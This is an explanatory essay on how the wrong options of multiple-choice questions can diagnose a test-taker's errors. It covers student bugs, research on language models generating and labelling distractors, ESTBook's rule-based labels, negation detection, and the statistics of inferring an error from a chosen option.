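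Two years later, in *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn said that a student has a bug only if it reproduces the student's answers to an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. They distinguished bugs from slips, in which people do something they didn't intend. A student who slipped may find the mistake by checking the work, but one who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will check 52 − 17 and get 45 again.

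Brown and VanLehn also tried to explain where bugs come from. In their theory, a student who never learned part of a procedure, or forgot it, reaches a step that seems impossible, such as borrowing from a zero. The student then improvises a repair and carries on. The theory was meant to generate all the bugs that students have and none that experts consider too absurd for any student to have. If it succeeded, it could help people write distractors by predicting wrong answers in skills that nobody had yet studied. Brown and VanLehn acknowledged faults in the part of the theory that generates incomplete procedures.

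Many students' errors don't fit a known bug. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors couldn't diagnose about half of the children. Some of those children may have made slips, changed rules during the test or followed a rule that the programs didn't include. A wrong answer on one item can therefore match a bug even if the student doesn't follow that rule consistently.

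### Harcourt's mathematics items

Harcourt's levels for mathematics come closer to separating wrong equations from wrong calculations. Jorgensen and colleagues put students at Level 1 if they use strategies unrelated to the task and rely too heavily on the numbers given in the question. Level 2 students can calculate but misunderstand the concept. Level 3 students understand more, but reason inconsistently or calculate badly.

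In one item, Janice has spent $222.46 before tax on climbing rope at $3.50 per metre, and the question is how many metres she could buy. The answer is 222.46 / 3.50, or 63.56. The four options combine two possible operations with two positions of the decimal point:

| | Decimal point correct | Decimal point one place too far right |
|---|---|---|
| Student divides | 63.56 m (key) | 635.6 m (Level 3) |
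| Student multiplies | 778.61 m (Level 2) | 7,786.1 m (Level 1) |

This design is good because a single choice provides evidence about both which operation the student used and where they placed the decimal point. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, the distractors in a conventional item would all come from place-value mistakes, so a student who multiplied would find no matching option. A rough estimate also easily rules out all three distractors here, since 100 metres would cost $350. A student who chose one of them probably didn't check whether the answer made sense.

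However, the levels don't separate the two kinds of error consistently. In another item, a vote on a school's team name gives Cobras 256 votes and the other three names 168 combined. The probability that a randomly chosen voter did not choose Cobras is 168/424, or 21/53. The Level 3 distractor is 21/32, or 168/256. A student who chose it divided by the votes for Cobras instead of by all the votes, then simplified the fraction correctly. That is a set-up error, whereas the Level 3 distractor for the rope comes from a decimal error after the right operation. Two students who usually choose Level 3 options could therefore need different lessons.

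### Faulty solutions that give the right answer

Harcourt's survey item has a more serious problem. Of the students at a conference, 10% (254 students) came by bus, 60% by car, 15% by subway and 15% by train. How many more came by car than by subway and train combined?

Since 254 is 10% of the total, there were 2,540 students. The car group had 1,524 students and the subway and train groups had 762 between them, so the difference is 1,524 − 762 = 762. The key is also an intermediate result, so a student who adds the subway and train groups and stops there gets full marks without finishing the solution.

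Jorgensen and colleagues' rationales for the distractors show how each of the other answers arises:

| Option | Calculation | Harcourt level | Where the solution goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 − (15 + 15) | 1 | The student gives percentage points instead of a number of students. |
| 1,524 | 60% of 2,540 | 2 | The student stops at the number who came by car. |
| 2,159 | 2,540 − 381 | 3 | The student subtracts 15% of the total from the total. |

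The ranking is questionable. A student who answers 30 has compared the right groups and needs only to take 30% of 2,540. One who answers 2,159 has found the number who did not come by subway, or the number who did not come by train, which is much further from what the question asks. Yet the scheme puts the first student at the lowest level and the second at the highest level it gives to a wrong answer.

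Changing two percentages would remove the coincidence. If 55% had come by car and 20% by subway, with the other figures unchanged, the subway and train groups would total 889 and the difference would be 508. The item writer could then use 889 as a distractor for students who stop after finding the total.

A similar coincidence can hide a wrong equation. Tang and colleagues describe a question about three consecutive odd integers that add up to 111, in which the test-taker has to give the smallest. The numbers go up in twos, so the equation is

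x + (x + 2) + (x + 4) = 111,

which gives 35, 37 and 39. The language model Claude instead wrote

x + (x + 1) + (x + 2) = 111,

which is the equation for consecutive integers of any kind. Its solution is 36, 37 and 38. These numbers also add up to 111, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake, though noticing that 36 is even would.

If the question had asked for the middle number, both equations would have given 37. For a given total, any equal spacing d gives the same middle number, because m − d, m and m + d add up to 3m. The smallest number, 37 − d, depends on the spacing the test-taker used, so the question has to ask for the smallest or largest number to test whether the equation is right.

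The original question has no answer options, but it could easily become a multiple-choice item. A distractor of 36 would match Claude's equation. Students who divide 111 by 3 and stop would choose 37. A choice of 39 would be harder to interpret, because a student could get it by reporting the largest number or by simplifying the correct equation to 3x + 6 = 111 and then adding 6 to 111 instead of subtracting it. A tester would need another item to tell which error the student made.

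### Making distractors by running a faulty procedure

A test writer can produce a distractor by writing out the correct solution, replacing one step with a mistake that students make, and carrying out the remaining steps correctly. For the expression 1 + 2 × 3 + 4, the correct answer is 11, because multiplication comes before addition. A student who works from left to right gets 13. A student who adds before multiplying calculates 3 × 7 and gets 21.

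This example comes from *MalAlgoQA*, a collection by Liu, Le and colleagues (2024) of 807 mathematics and 290 reading questions for grades 3 to 11, with a rationale for every option. They call the rationale behind a wrong option a "malgorithm", a chain of reasoning in which some steps are correct and at least one is not.

After running the faulty procedure, the writer has to check that the result differs from the key, and should check whether another error leads to the same number. In one *MalAlgoQA* item, each side of a 3-inch square grows by 3 inches, and the student is asked how many times larger the new area is. The answer is 36 / 9 = 4. The rationale for the option 9 is that the student squared the change in length. But the original square's area is also 9 square inches, so a student who found that area and stopped could choose the same option.

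Liu and colleagues used these rationales to test whether language models could recognize the reasoning behind an answer. They gave a model a question, one of its options and all four rationales, and asked which rationale led to that option. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o matched 95.7% of correct answers to their rationales but only 66.1% of wrong ones. GPT-3.5, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, matched 86.3% and 14.7%. Random choice would give 25%, so GPT-3.5 was probably often picking the rationale for the correct answer even when the option was wrong. Worked examples in the prompt barely helped, and GPT-4o's score on wrong answers fell slightly, to 65.1%.

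#### From common errors to simulated ones

By 2024, researchers were also using language models to write distractors. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites Feng and colleagues (2024) as an example of work that learns error patterns common to large groups of students. It also cites DiVERT (Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), a system that represents misconceptions shared by a group. Both approaches give every student the same distractors.

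More recent models can do much of this without special training. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) gave 429 school mathematics questions, without their options, to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 and asked for three distractors per question. They analysed 240 of the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its answer.

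The researchers wanted to know whether the models started from a student's mistake or merely altered the correct answer. Changing 4/3 to −4/3, for example, gives a similar-looking number that may not correspond to a misconception. But a student who divides 1/3 by 1/2 and forgets to invert the second fraction gets 1/6 instead of 2/3, so choosing a distractor of 1/6 would reveal that mistake.

The models mostly created distractors by introducing mistakes into a correct solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a full solution before proposing any distractors in 92.5% of its traces, and GLM-4.7 did so in 97.8%. In about three quarters of these cases (71.2% and 76.3%), the model then introduced an error at a particular step. The models relied on altering the answer in only about 3% of traces, mainly for questions about rounding or estimating size.

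Writing out the reasoning also improved the results. DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced 34% of the human experts' distractors when it had to give its own immediately, and 52% when it reasoned first. GLM-4.7 improved from 42% to 52%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also offered the correct answer as a distractor less often, with the average number of correct answers among its three suggestions falling from 0.39 to 0.02.

A model's distractor can differ from the experts' and still follow from the same error, so the remaining gap doesn't mean that half of the models' distractors were bad. To test how well DeepSeek-V3.2 could carry out a faulty procedure, Zengaffinen and colleagues gave it descriptions of errors and asked it to answer as a student making them. Its answers were consistent with the descriptions 92% of the time but matched the experts' distractors for the same error only 62% of the time. A description often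 allows more than one answer. "Misplaces the decimal point", for example, could turn 63.56 metres of rope into 635.6 or 6.356.

Zengaffinen and colleagues attribute the models' failures mainly to two other causes. First, a model that gets the question wrong has no reliable solution to introduce errors into. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct answer raised its match with the experts from 52% to 56%. This evidence is modest, because a more structured prompt raised the match to 55%, and that improvement was not statistically significant. Second, the models sometimes generated good distractors and then rejected them. In 30 questions with poor results, they discarded an average of about one plausible distractor per question.

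#### Working backwards from a student's answer

Wu and colleagues instead start with an option that a student chose and use simulated errors to search for a sequence of steps that could have led to it. At each step, a language model generates the correct continuation and several mistaken ones. The system favours sequences that end at the student's answer and that the model rates as realistic.

The search also allows for students who stop too early. In one example, a student has to count relations and correctly calculates 2 × 3 = 6, but misses the last step, 2⁶ = 64. If the search did not allow early stopping, it could explain an answer of 6 only by assuming a faulty calculation.

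The system then uses the errors it has found to predict the same student's wrong answers to new questions. On questions from the teaching platform Eedi, 32.1% of its predictions with DeepSeek-V3 matched the student's actual choice, compared with 27.1% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. The gain was small, and most predictions were still wrong. A plausible sequence of steps can also lead to the option the student chose without being the steps the student took.

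### Do language models write wrong equations or miscalculate?

Claude's mistake with the odd integers was in the equation, and some of Tang and colleagues' other examples also involve correct arithmetic or none. GPT-4V made a set-up error when finding a profit margin from a table by subtracting costs from the number of units sold instead of from revenue. On another question, it had to compare the square of the average of 3 and 7 with the average of their squares. It correctly calculated the values as 25 and 29 but gave the first as greater.

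The researchers use "arithmetic" loosely here too. Their "arithmetic and normalization mistakes" include finding the right part of a chart but failing to convert an absolute difference into a percentage. A model that does this has used the wrong formula, even if its calculations are correct.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of error is. Tang and colleagues make conflicting statements about which step models find hardest. At one point they write that models often produce a correct equation and then fail at the arithmetic. But in their analysis of wrong options, they call the equation the most severe weakness in numerical questions and the final calculation relatively robust. Their figures support the second account, since the models scored only 49% to 56% on writing the equation. Prompts that made models verify their equations also raised scores.

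The 49% to 56% may exaggerate the problem, though. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model than most of those in ESTBook, answered 97.6% of their mathematics questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. ESTBook's questions are harder, but the difference is large enough to raise doubts about how the equations were marked. Tang and colleagues used software to check whether each equation was equivalent to a reference equation. Such a check can handle rearranged terms but may reject a valid equation that uses a different unknown. For the odd integers, a model could call the middle number m, write 3m = 111 and subtract 2 from the result. This solution is correct and shorter, but 3m = 111 is not a rearrangement of the equation for the smallest number.

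ESTBook tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make a different mix of errors. A tester can measure the mix for any model by asking it the same questions with different kinds of help. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without help, 72 with a calculator and 96 when given the correct equation. Most of its errors then come from setting up the problem or writing the equation, and few come from calculation. If the calculator alone raised the score to 96, most of the errors would be in calculation.

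## Labelling wrong options with lexical and syntactic analysis

A teacher can sort the options of one item by hand in a few minutes. ESTBook has 10,576 questions from five exams, so Tang and colleagues used software to assign its four classes: direct contradiction, out of scope, partial truth and execution error. The software compares words, analyses grammar and matches numbers, and experts then checked a random subset of the results. (Some of the questions have no options to label. For example, 150 GRE questions ask for a typed number, and 352 IELTS listening questions ask for a short written answer.)

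Tang and colleagues deliberately kept generative language models out of this work. They were building a benchmark for such models and worried that using one would introduce biases or false information, or contaminate the test data. A model that had written the labels might also have an unfair advantage when later tested on them. Fixed rules avoid this and give the same result every time. They call their method "non-AI", which is a loose description because spaCy, the grammar software they give as an example, relies on models trained on sentences that people have analysed.

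### The publishers' explanations

Test publishers print practice questions with explanations of why the key is right and, often, why each wrong option is wrong. All three of ESTBook's labelling rules depend on these explanations in some way.

The software first breaks the explanation of the correct answer into steps. From "First, calculate the volume", it extracts the verb "calculate" and its object, "volume". It then uses a list of trigger phrases to link each step to a stage of the solution. For example, "According to the passage" signals that the solver is searching for evidence, and "let x be" next to numbers or mathematical symbols signals that the solver is writing an equation.

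The next stage labels the wrong options. This invented item gives each rule something to do:

*The museum closed its map room in March because the room was losing money. The roof was not leaking. The room cost £900 a month to run, and 60 visitors a month paid £10 each. The maps are now in the town library.*

*Why did the map room close?*

The key is "The room was losing £300 a month." Its explanation is that visitors paid 60 × £10 = £600, which was £300 less than the running cost. The wrong options have these explanations:

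| Wrong option | Explanation | Class by ESTBook's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The roof was leaking. | The text states that the roof was not leaking. | Direct contradiction |
| The maps are now in the town library. | This is true, but it does not explain why the room closed. | Partial truth |
| Few people like old maps. | The text doesn't indicate that few people like old maps. | Out of scope |
| The room was losing £600 a month. | £600 is what visitors paid. | Execution error |

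### Overlap and TF-IDF

The first rule looks for partial truths. If an option shares many words with the passage but the explanation marks it as incorrect, the software usually labels it a partial truth. The simplest measure is

overlap = different words in the option that also occur in the passage / different words in the option.

All four words in "The roof was leaking" occur in the passage, so its overlap is 100%. The option about the town library also scores 100%. "Few people like old maps" shares only "maps", so it scores 20%. The option about losing £600 shares every word except the amount, so it scores 6/7, or 86%.

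The key also scores 86%, for the same reason. The software applies the rule only to wrong options, so it doesn't mislabel the key. But high overlap mainly shows that the writer took the wording from the passage, so it doesn't distinguish a trap from a correct answer.

Plain overlap counts "the" as heavily as "leaking". TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rarer words. A common version of the formula is

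weight of word w in text d = (times w occurs in d) × ln(N / n_w),

where N is the number of texts in a collection and n_w is the number that contain w. Suppose the collection has 1,000 passages. "The" occurs in all of them, so its weight is ln(1) = 0. If "was" occurs in 900, "not" in 500, "roof" in 10 and "leaking" in 2, their weights are 0.11, 0.69, 4.61 and 6.21.

To compare two texts, the software can treat each one as a list of weights and calculate the cosine similarity, which for texts a and b is

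Σ a_w b_w / (√Σ a_w² × √Σ b_w²).

The result runs from 0, when the texts have no weighted words in common, to 1, when their word weights are in the same proportions. For "The roof was leaking" and "The roof was not leaking", it is 0.996. If every word counted equally, it would be 0.89. TF-IDF makes the missing "not" even harder to detect because it gives little weight to common words such as "not".

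Early systems for generating distractors had similar limits. They chose wrong answers by word frequency and part of speech. In *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues (2024) conclude that these features miss the relations in meaning that make a distractor plausible in context.

### Parsing a negated sentence

The second rule detects contradictions by searching the explanation of a wrong option for a negation cue, an expression that introduces a negation. Tang and colleagues give "not", "never" and "lacks" as examples. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) notes that a cue can also be a phrase, a prefix such as "im-" or a suffix such as "-less". The CondaQA question set contains over 200 different cues, including "refuse", "absence" and "instead of", so a short list will miss some.

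To find out what a cue negates, the software uses a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. For "The roof was not leaking", the links are:

| Word | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | roof | Determiner |
| roof | leaking | Subject |
| was | leaking | Auxiliary verb |
| not | leaking | Negation |
| leaking | None | Main verb of the sentence |

The negation scope, the part of the sentence that the cue applies to, is "the roof was leaking", which is identical to the wrong option. The explanation negates this option, so the software can label the option a direct contradiction.

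The negated idea may be several dependency links away from the cue. *D-Neg* (Hammerla, Lücking and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "no evidence of" followed by a medical finding. "No" depends on "evidence", and the finding depends on "evidence" through "of". A rule for such phrases has to follow both links to identify the finding as negated.

#### "The text doesn't indicate"

Tang and colleagues require the explanation to point out a "negation mismatch" between the option and the text, but they don't specify how the software recognizes one. A simple search for negation words would label three of the four wrong options as contradictions, because their explanations contain "not" or "doesn't".

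Comparing the option with the negation scope rules out one of these. In "it does not explain why the room closed", the scope is unrelated to the town library. But in "The text doesn't indicate that few people like old maps", the scope includes the whole option, "few people like old maps". The software would label this a contradiction, although the text has no information on the matter.

Publishers do write explanations like this. The first question in College Board's *SAT Practice Test #10 Answer Explanations* (2025) is about the role of the general store in rural communities, and one wrong option is "rival". The explanation for that option is "The text doesn't indicate that the general store was a rival of anything." The option lacks support, but the words "the general store was a rival" fall within the scope of a negation. College Board's *SAT Practice Test #6 Answer Explanations* (2022)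 also rejects an option on its first question because of what the text "doesn't suggest".

A stricter rule could require the cue to depend directly on the option's main verb. This works for the map room, because "not" depends on "leaking" and "doesn't" negates "indicate" instead of "like". But it would miss the contradiction in "It is not true that the roof was leaking", where "not" doesn't depend on "leaking", and in "The text describes the roof as sound", which has no negation cue. The same wrong option can therefore get a different label when the publisher words the explanation differently.

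Software could treat phrases such as "doesn't indicate" and "doesn't mention" in a publisher's explanation as signs of an out-of-scope option. This would help with many explanations but not all, because a passage that contradicts an option also doesn't indicate that the option is true. A publisher may therefore use "doesn't indicate" for both out-of-scope and contradicted options.

### Matching numbers to an unfinished solution

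The third rule applies to quantitative questions. The software finds the numbers and variables in a wrong option using regular expressions (search patterns for text, such as a pound sign followed by digits) and named entity recognition (which picks out names, dates and amounts). It then compares them with the results a solver would get partway through the solution, and labels the option an execution error if they match. In the map room item, £600 matches the result of 60 × £10, the step before subtracting from £900.

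One of Tang and colleagues' sample algebra questions shows how much this rule can cover. It asks for x in

(2x − 3) / (x + 1) = 4.

Multiplying out gives 2x − 3 = 4x + 4, and so 2x = −7. The option x = −7 matches what a student would have before dividing by 2, so the software could label it correctly. Two other options, 7/3 and −7/3, don't appear in this solution. They may come from a wrong formula or a mistake in rearranging the equation. ESTBook's definition of an execution error includes such mistakes, but a search for intermediate results can't find them.

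The sample question also has no correct option. The answer is x = −3.5, but the remaining choices are 7 and "no solution exists". Tang and colleagues report checking every question in the benchmark for correctness, so this may be a mistake in the illustration. Still, a rule that classifies wrong options can't detect that the option marked correct is also wrong.

Matching numbers is still a reasonable method for options that come from stopping early. But a match can be accidental, especially with small whole numbers, and different errors can give the same result, as with the enlarged square in *MalAlgoQA*. A more reliable program would run a list of known faulty procedures and record every one that produces the option, instead of checking only the correct solution.

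### When more than one rule applies

The table applies the rules to the whole map room item. It assumes a cut-off of 80% for high overlap, since Tang and colleagues give none, and that the negation rule compares the option with the full negation scope.

| Wrong option | Overlap rule | Negation rule | Number rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roof was leaking. | Partial truth | Direct contradiction | No label |
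| The maps are now in the town library. | Partial truth | No label | No label |
| Few people like old maps. | No label | Direct contradiction | No label |
| The room was losing £600 a month. | Partial truth | No label | Execution error |

Two options match two rules each. If the software applies the overlap rule first and stops at the first match, it labels both partial truths, and only the option about the library gets the right class. If it applies the overlap rule last, it labels three of the four options correctly. Tang and colleagues don't specify an order for the rules, so another team could follow their description and get different labels from the same questions.

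The roof option is a typical problem case. Deleting "not" from a sentence in the passage is an easy way to write a contradiction, and the result always has total overlap with the passage. It therefore makes sense to apply the negation and number rules first, since they test for something more specific than shared words.

No ordering of the three rules labels "Few people like old maps" correctly, because none of them assigns the out-of-scope class. Software could assign that class to every unmatched option, but the class would then include options that the other rules should have caught. Suppose a wrong option is "Rain was getting in", and its explanation is that the text describes the roof as sound. The option contradicts the text, but the software would label it out of scope because the overlap is only 50% and the explanation has no negation.

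Out-of-scope options can also borrow words from the passage. "The museum was losing visitors to the town library" goes well beyond the text, but all of its words occur there, so its overlap is 100% and the overlap rule would label it a partial truth.

If the software puts options with high overlap in the partial-truth class, a model that often chooses options from that class may be favouring words from the passage rather than having trouble with partly true statements. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need labels that don't depend on overlap, such as the *Chronologic* editors' judgments of partial validity.

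### How accurate are negation detectors?

Even a well-designed negation rule depends on software that can find cues and scopes. Researchers usually measure this software with F1, which combines precision (the share of words it marks that it should have marked) and recall (the share of the words it should have marked that it did mark):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.56 has an F1 of 0.66.

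By 2019, negation detectors did very well on text like their training data. *NegBERT* (2019) reports F1 scores for scope of 92.4 out of 100 on Sherlock Holmes stories and 95.7 on biomedical abstracts. Scores fell sharply on unfamiliar text. In *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training* (2022), the average scope score before the paper's own improvements was 90.6 on the training dataset and 73.4 on others. Part of the drop comes from different rules for marking scope. For example, annotators of the biomedical texts included the negation cue in the scope, while annotators of the Sherlock Holmes stories left it out.

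Hammerla and colleagues removed this inconsistency and built a detector that uses dependency links. On English text, its average scores were:

| Task | Same dataset as training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cues | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Finding scopes | 95.3 | 88.8 |

These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for marked words with the F1 for all other words. A high F1 for the other words is easy to get because most words are outside any negation. If 10% of words are in a scope, a detector that never marks any still has a macro F1 of about 47. Gemma 3 1B, given a few examples in its prompt, scored only about 50, which is little better. It has about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so its score is weak evidence of how they would do.

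The detector was less reliable when the cue was a noun, verb or adjective, though such cues were rare in the test. It might therefore make more mistakes on "lacks", one of Tang and colleagues' examples, than on "not". It also made more mistakes on words that were many links from the main verb, which could affect its results on long explanations with nested clauses.

In *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) marked negations in German transcripts of 27 survey interviews and used them to test a similar detector. Versions trained on other datasets, translated into German, scored at most 0.82 for cues and 0.61 for scopes, and a version trained on the interviews scored 0.88 and 0.66. These scores are F1 on the marked words alone, so they are not directly comparable with the macro scores. The test set had only 37 negations.

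Every version found nearly all cases of "nicht" (not) and "nie" (never), and most of the differences between versions came from rarer cues. The interview-trained version tended to mark too little of the scope, averaging 3.6 words where people had marked 5.1. People did not fully agree with each other either, scoring 0.87 for cues and 0.81 for scopes on an agreement index where 1 is perfect.

Negation scope scores can also overstate a detector's performance because researchers often supply the location of the cue. *Scope resolution of predicted negation cues* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which F1 fell by 4% when the detector used cues found by software.

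Exam explanations are probably easier for negation detectors than interviews, because they are carefully edited and the College Board's examples put a plain "doesn't" on the main verb. Detectors should find most of these cues. But even a perfect scope detector would have trouble with the "rival" explanation, since the mistake is treating everything in the scope as something the text denies. For labelling wrong options, improving the rule for interpreting the scope would therefore help more than improving the detector.

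### The experts' check

Educators who knew the exams reviewed a random subset of ESTBook's labels and solution steps. Tang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa above 0.85 and conclude that the method extracts the labels and steps successfully.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, and the chance figure depends on how often each rater uses each class. Suppose two raters label 100 options, and each calls 55 partial truths, 30 contradictions, 10 execution errors and 5 out of scope. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on

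0.55² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.405,

or about 40% of the options. If they in fact agree on 92%, then

kappa = (0.92 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.87.

That is well above the minimum of 0.60 that Testa and colleagues accepted.

However, it isn't clear whose agreement the ESTBook figure measures. Tang and colleagues call it inter-rater reliability and write that the experts evaluated how well the software's labels matched the purpose of each question. If two experts judged whether each label was right, the kappa may show only that they agreed with each other, and they could have agreed perfectly even if they judged a third of the labels to be wrong.

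The figure is better evidence if it compares the software with the experts. But experts who see a plausible label before deciding may accept it when they would otherwise have chosen another. The figure also combines the solution steps with the labels for wrong options, and the software may have been better at one than the other.

The size of the subset also matters, but Tang and colleagues don't give it. With 92% agreement and 40% expected by chance, the margin of error would be about 0.13 either side of 0.87 for a sample of 50 options, and about 0.04 for 500.

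A high kappa can even hide the complete failure of one class. Suppose the experts label options in the proportions above, and the software agrees with them on everything except the 5 out-of-scope options, which it calls partial truths. The two agree on 95% of options, and the expected agreement is

0.55 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.43.

Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or 0.91, although the software never assigns the out-of-scope class. If out-of-scope options were more common, this failure would lower kappa more. The reported figure is therefore decent evidence that experts found most labels reasonable, if they were rating the labels, but the rule for out-of-scope options is still missing. Separate results for each class would show how well the software identifies each one, especially if the experts chose their labels before seeing the software's.

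### Labels from people

People can label distractors more precisely, but a precise label often applies to only a few distractors. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) describes 1,869 mathematics questions from Eedi. Expert educators wrote the distractors and labels. Of the 5,607 distractors, 4,370 have a label, and the labels name 1,604 different misconceptions, an average of fewer than three distractors for each.

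Only 23 misconceptions have at least 15 distractors each, and together they account for 565 distractors, or 13% of those labelled. These labels are useful to a teacher who wants to know why a student chose a particular answer, but measuring how often a language model makes each kind of error would require merging most of them into broader classes. ESTBook's four classes, by contrast, are too broad.

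Expert labels can also serve as a standard for testing software. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) gives a model an Eedi question and a wrong answer, has it describe the misconception, and compares the description with the expert's. The same kind of test would work for ESTBook's four classes.

### Labels from language models

Zengaffinen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark which of eight strategies appeared in other models' reasoning about distractors. They checked 32 of these texts by hand and found an average precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.95. Precision was lowest, at 0.86, for the label for choosing the final set of distractors. The result is encouraging for labelling text with a fixed list of classes, but the classes here were steps in writing distractors, not the errors behind them.

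In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), a language model described the misconception that might lead a student to choose each wrong answer in immunology and physiology questions. Faculty members rated 93.8% of these descriptions "Excellent" for plausibility, accuracy, relevance and clarity, including all 20 in physiology. They might have written different descriptions themselves, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy against independent labels.

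Graders who agree on whether an answer is right may still disagree about the error behind a wrong one. *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) compares a language model's grading with a person's. Their figures for the share of completely correct answers differed by at most three percentage points. But the model's error categories did not match the distractors in the multiple-choice version of the test. Its largest category on one question, misapplying a type of collision, had no corresponding distractor. The mismatch may come from gaps in the distractors, since they also failed to cover some ways students misapplied a principle.

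Models also handle negation much better now than when researchers first had reason to prefer fixed rules. Rezaei and Blanco used rules based on spaCy's dependency links to add or remove a negation in Wikipedia sentences, and 96% of a sample of 100 were correct. GPT-4 and Llama 2 kept making other changes to preserve the original meaning. The task was easy for rules, however, because it covered only "not", "n't" and "never", and only in statements with a single negation on the main verb.

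*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the problem with "doesn't indicate". Models received sets of logical rules in ordinary language, with instructions on how to interpret negation. Under one interpretation, a statement can be undefined instead of true or false. Two frontier models got every answer right on the main test, while the strongest open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the interpretation. With clear instructions, a leading model can evidently distinguish "false" from "undefined", a distinction that ESTBook's negation rule may fail to make.

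These results weaken the argument that language models are too inaccurate to use for labelling. Bias is still a concern if a model labels the questions it will later answer, but researchers can use a model from another developer, or use several models and send disagreements to an expert. They can also publish the instructions and labels so others can check them. Keeping models out of the labelling doesn't prevent contamination, because ESTBook's questions come from public sources that developers may already have used for training.

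None of these studies compares rules, people and a current language model on ESTBook's classes, so nobody knows how much their results would differ. Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery (2025), in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, reviewed ways of judging distractors written by software and found no agreement on which are best. Some of these methods also don't match how distractors perform in real exams.

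Comparing the rules and the model directly would take fairly little work. Two experts could label 400 wrong options without seeing any other labels, with about 100 from each class so that rare classes are tested properly. The researchers could then score both methods against the labels the experts agreed on, and run both again with reworded explanations. If a method gave different labels for "The roof was sound" and "The roof was not leaking", its labels would depend on the publisher's wording rather than the error in the option.

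## Inferring an error from a chosen option

Even when a distractor has the right label, the diagnosis can be wrong. Experts may agree that $75 is what someone gets by taking 25% of the sale price, but a student or a language model that chooses $75 may have done something else. To get from the option to the error, a tester relies on three premises:

| Premise | How it can fail | What a tester can do |
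|---|---|---|
| Only one error leads to the option. | Two errors give the same answer. | Add an item on which the two errors lead to different options. |
| The test-taker reached the option by making that error. | The test-taker guessed, ruled out the other options, or reacted to the option's position or wording. | Compare the choices with chance, reorder the options, remove the question, or ask for a free answer. |
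| The test-taker makes the same error on other items. | It was a slip. | Offer the same error on several items. |

A teacher who wants to help one student needs all three, but a researcher counting a model's errors over a thousand items can tolerate some guesses and slips, as long as they fall evenly across the classes of distractor.

### When two errors lead to the same option

In the question about three consecutive odd integers that add up to 111, a student could get 39 by giving the largest number instead of the smallest, or by adding 6 to 111 instead of subtracting it. Suppose 1,000 students take a version with four options. Eighty give the largest number, 40 make the algebra mistake, and 200 guess blindly, with about 50 of them choosing 39. If nobody else chooses 39, only 80 of the roughly 170 students who chose it, or about 47%, misread the question.

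This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(error | option) = P(option | error) × P(error) / P(option).

In this example, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 × 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47 that a test taker who chose the option made the error it was designed to detect. If nobody reached the same option through the algebra mistake, the probability would be 0.08 / 0.13, or 62%. If nobody guessed either, it would be 100%.

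Changing the total won't separate the two errors, because both always give the number 2 above the average of the three, while the correct answer is 2 below it. The tester needs a different kind of item, such as *Two numbers add up to 39, and the larger is 3 more than twice the smaller. What is the smaller?* The answer is 12. A student who reports the wrong number gives 27, and one who adds 3 instead of subtracting it gives 14.

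A second item strengthens the diagnosis only if the error persists. Suppose 60 of the 80 students who misread the first question also misread the second and choose 27, along with a quarter of the 50 guessers. Among students who chose both 39 and 27, about 83% misread both questions (60 / 72.5). If misreading was a temporary lapse that only 8 of the 80 repeated, the figure would be 39%, lower than it was after one item.

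*The Nedelsky Model for Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Verstralen and colleagues, 2003) describes test-takers who first eliminate the options they recognize as wrong and then guess among the rest. A student might see that the coat can't have cost $45 and that 25% doesn't mean $25, and then guess between $75 and $80. Choosing $75 would then be evidence of what the student could rule out, not of a belief about the sale price. Balepur and colleagues recommend one remedy from education, elimination scoring, in which test-takers cross out wrong options until they are unsure. This student would cross out neither $75 nor $80.

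### The error share expected by chance

The share of a model's errors that falls in each distractor class is misleading when a test has more distractors of one class than another. If two thirds of the wrong options are partial truths, a model that picks wrong options at random will choose partial truths in about two thirds of its errors.

To find the share expected by chance, take each item that the test-taker got wrong and work out what fraction of its distractors belong to the class. Then average these fractions:

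expected share of class k = (1 / W) × Σ (distractors of class k on the item / all distractors on the item),

where the sum runs over the W items with wrong answers. For example, suppose a model gets 100 items wrong. Sixty of them have two partial truths and a direct contradiction, and the other 40 have a partial truth, a direct contradiction and an out-of-scope option. The expected share of partial truths is (60 × 2/3 + 40 × 1/3) / 100, or 53.3%.

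| Class | Observed share | Expected share | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial truth | 55% | 53.3% | 1.03 |
| Direct contradiction | 25% | 33.3% | 0.75 |
| Out of scope | 20% | 13.3% | 1.50 |

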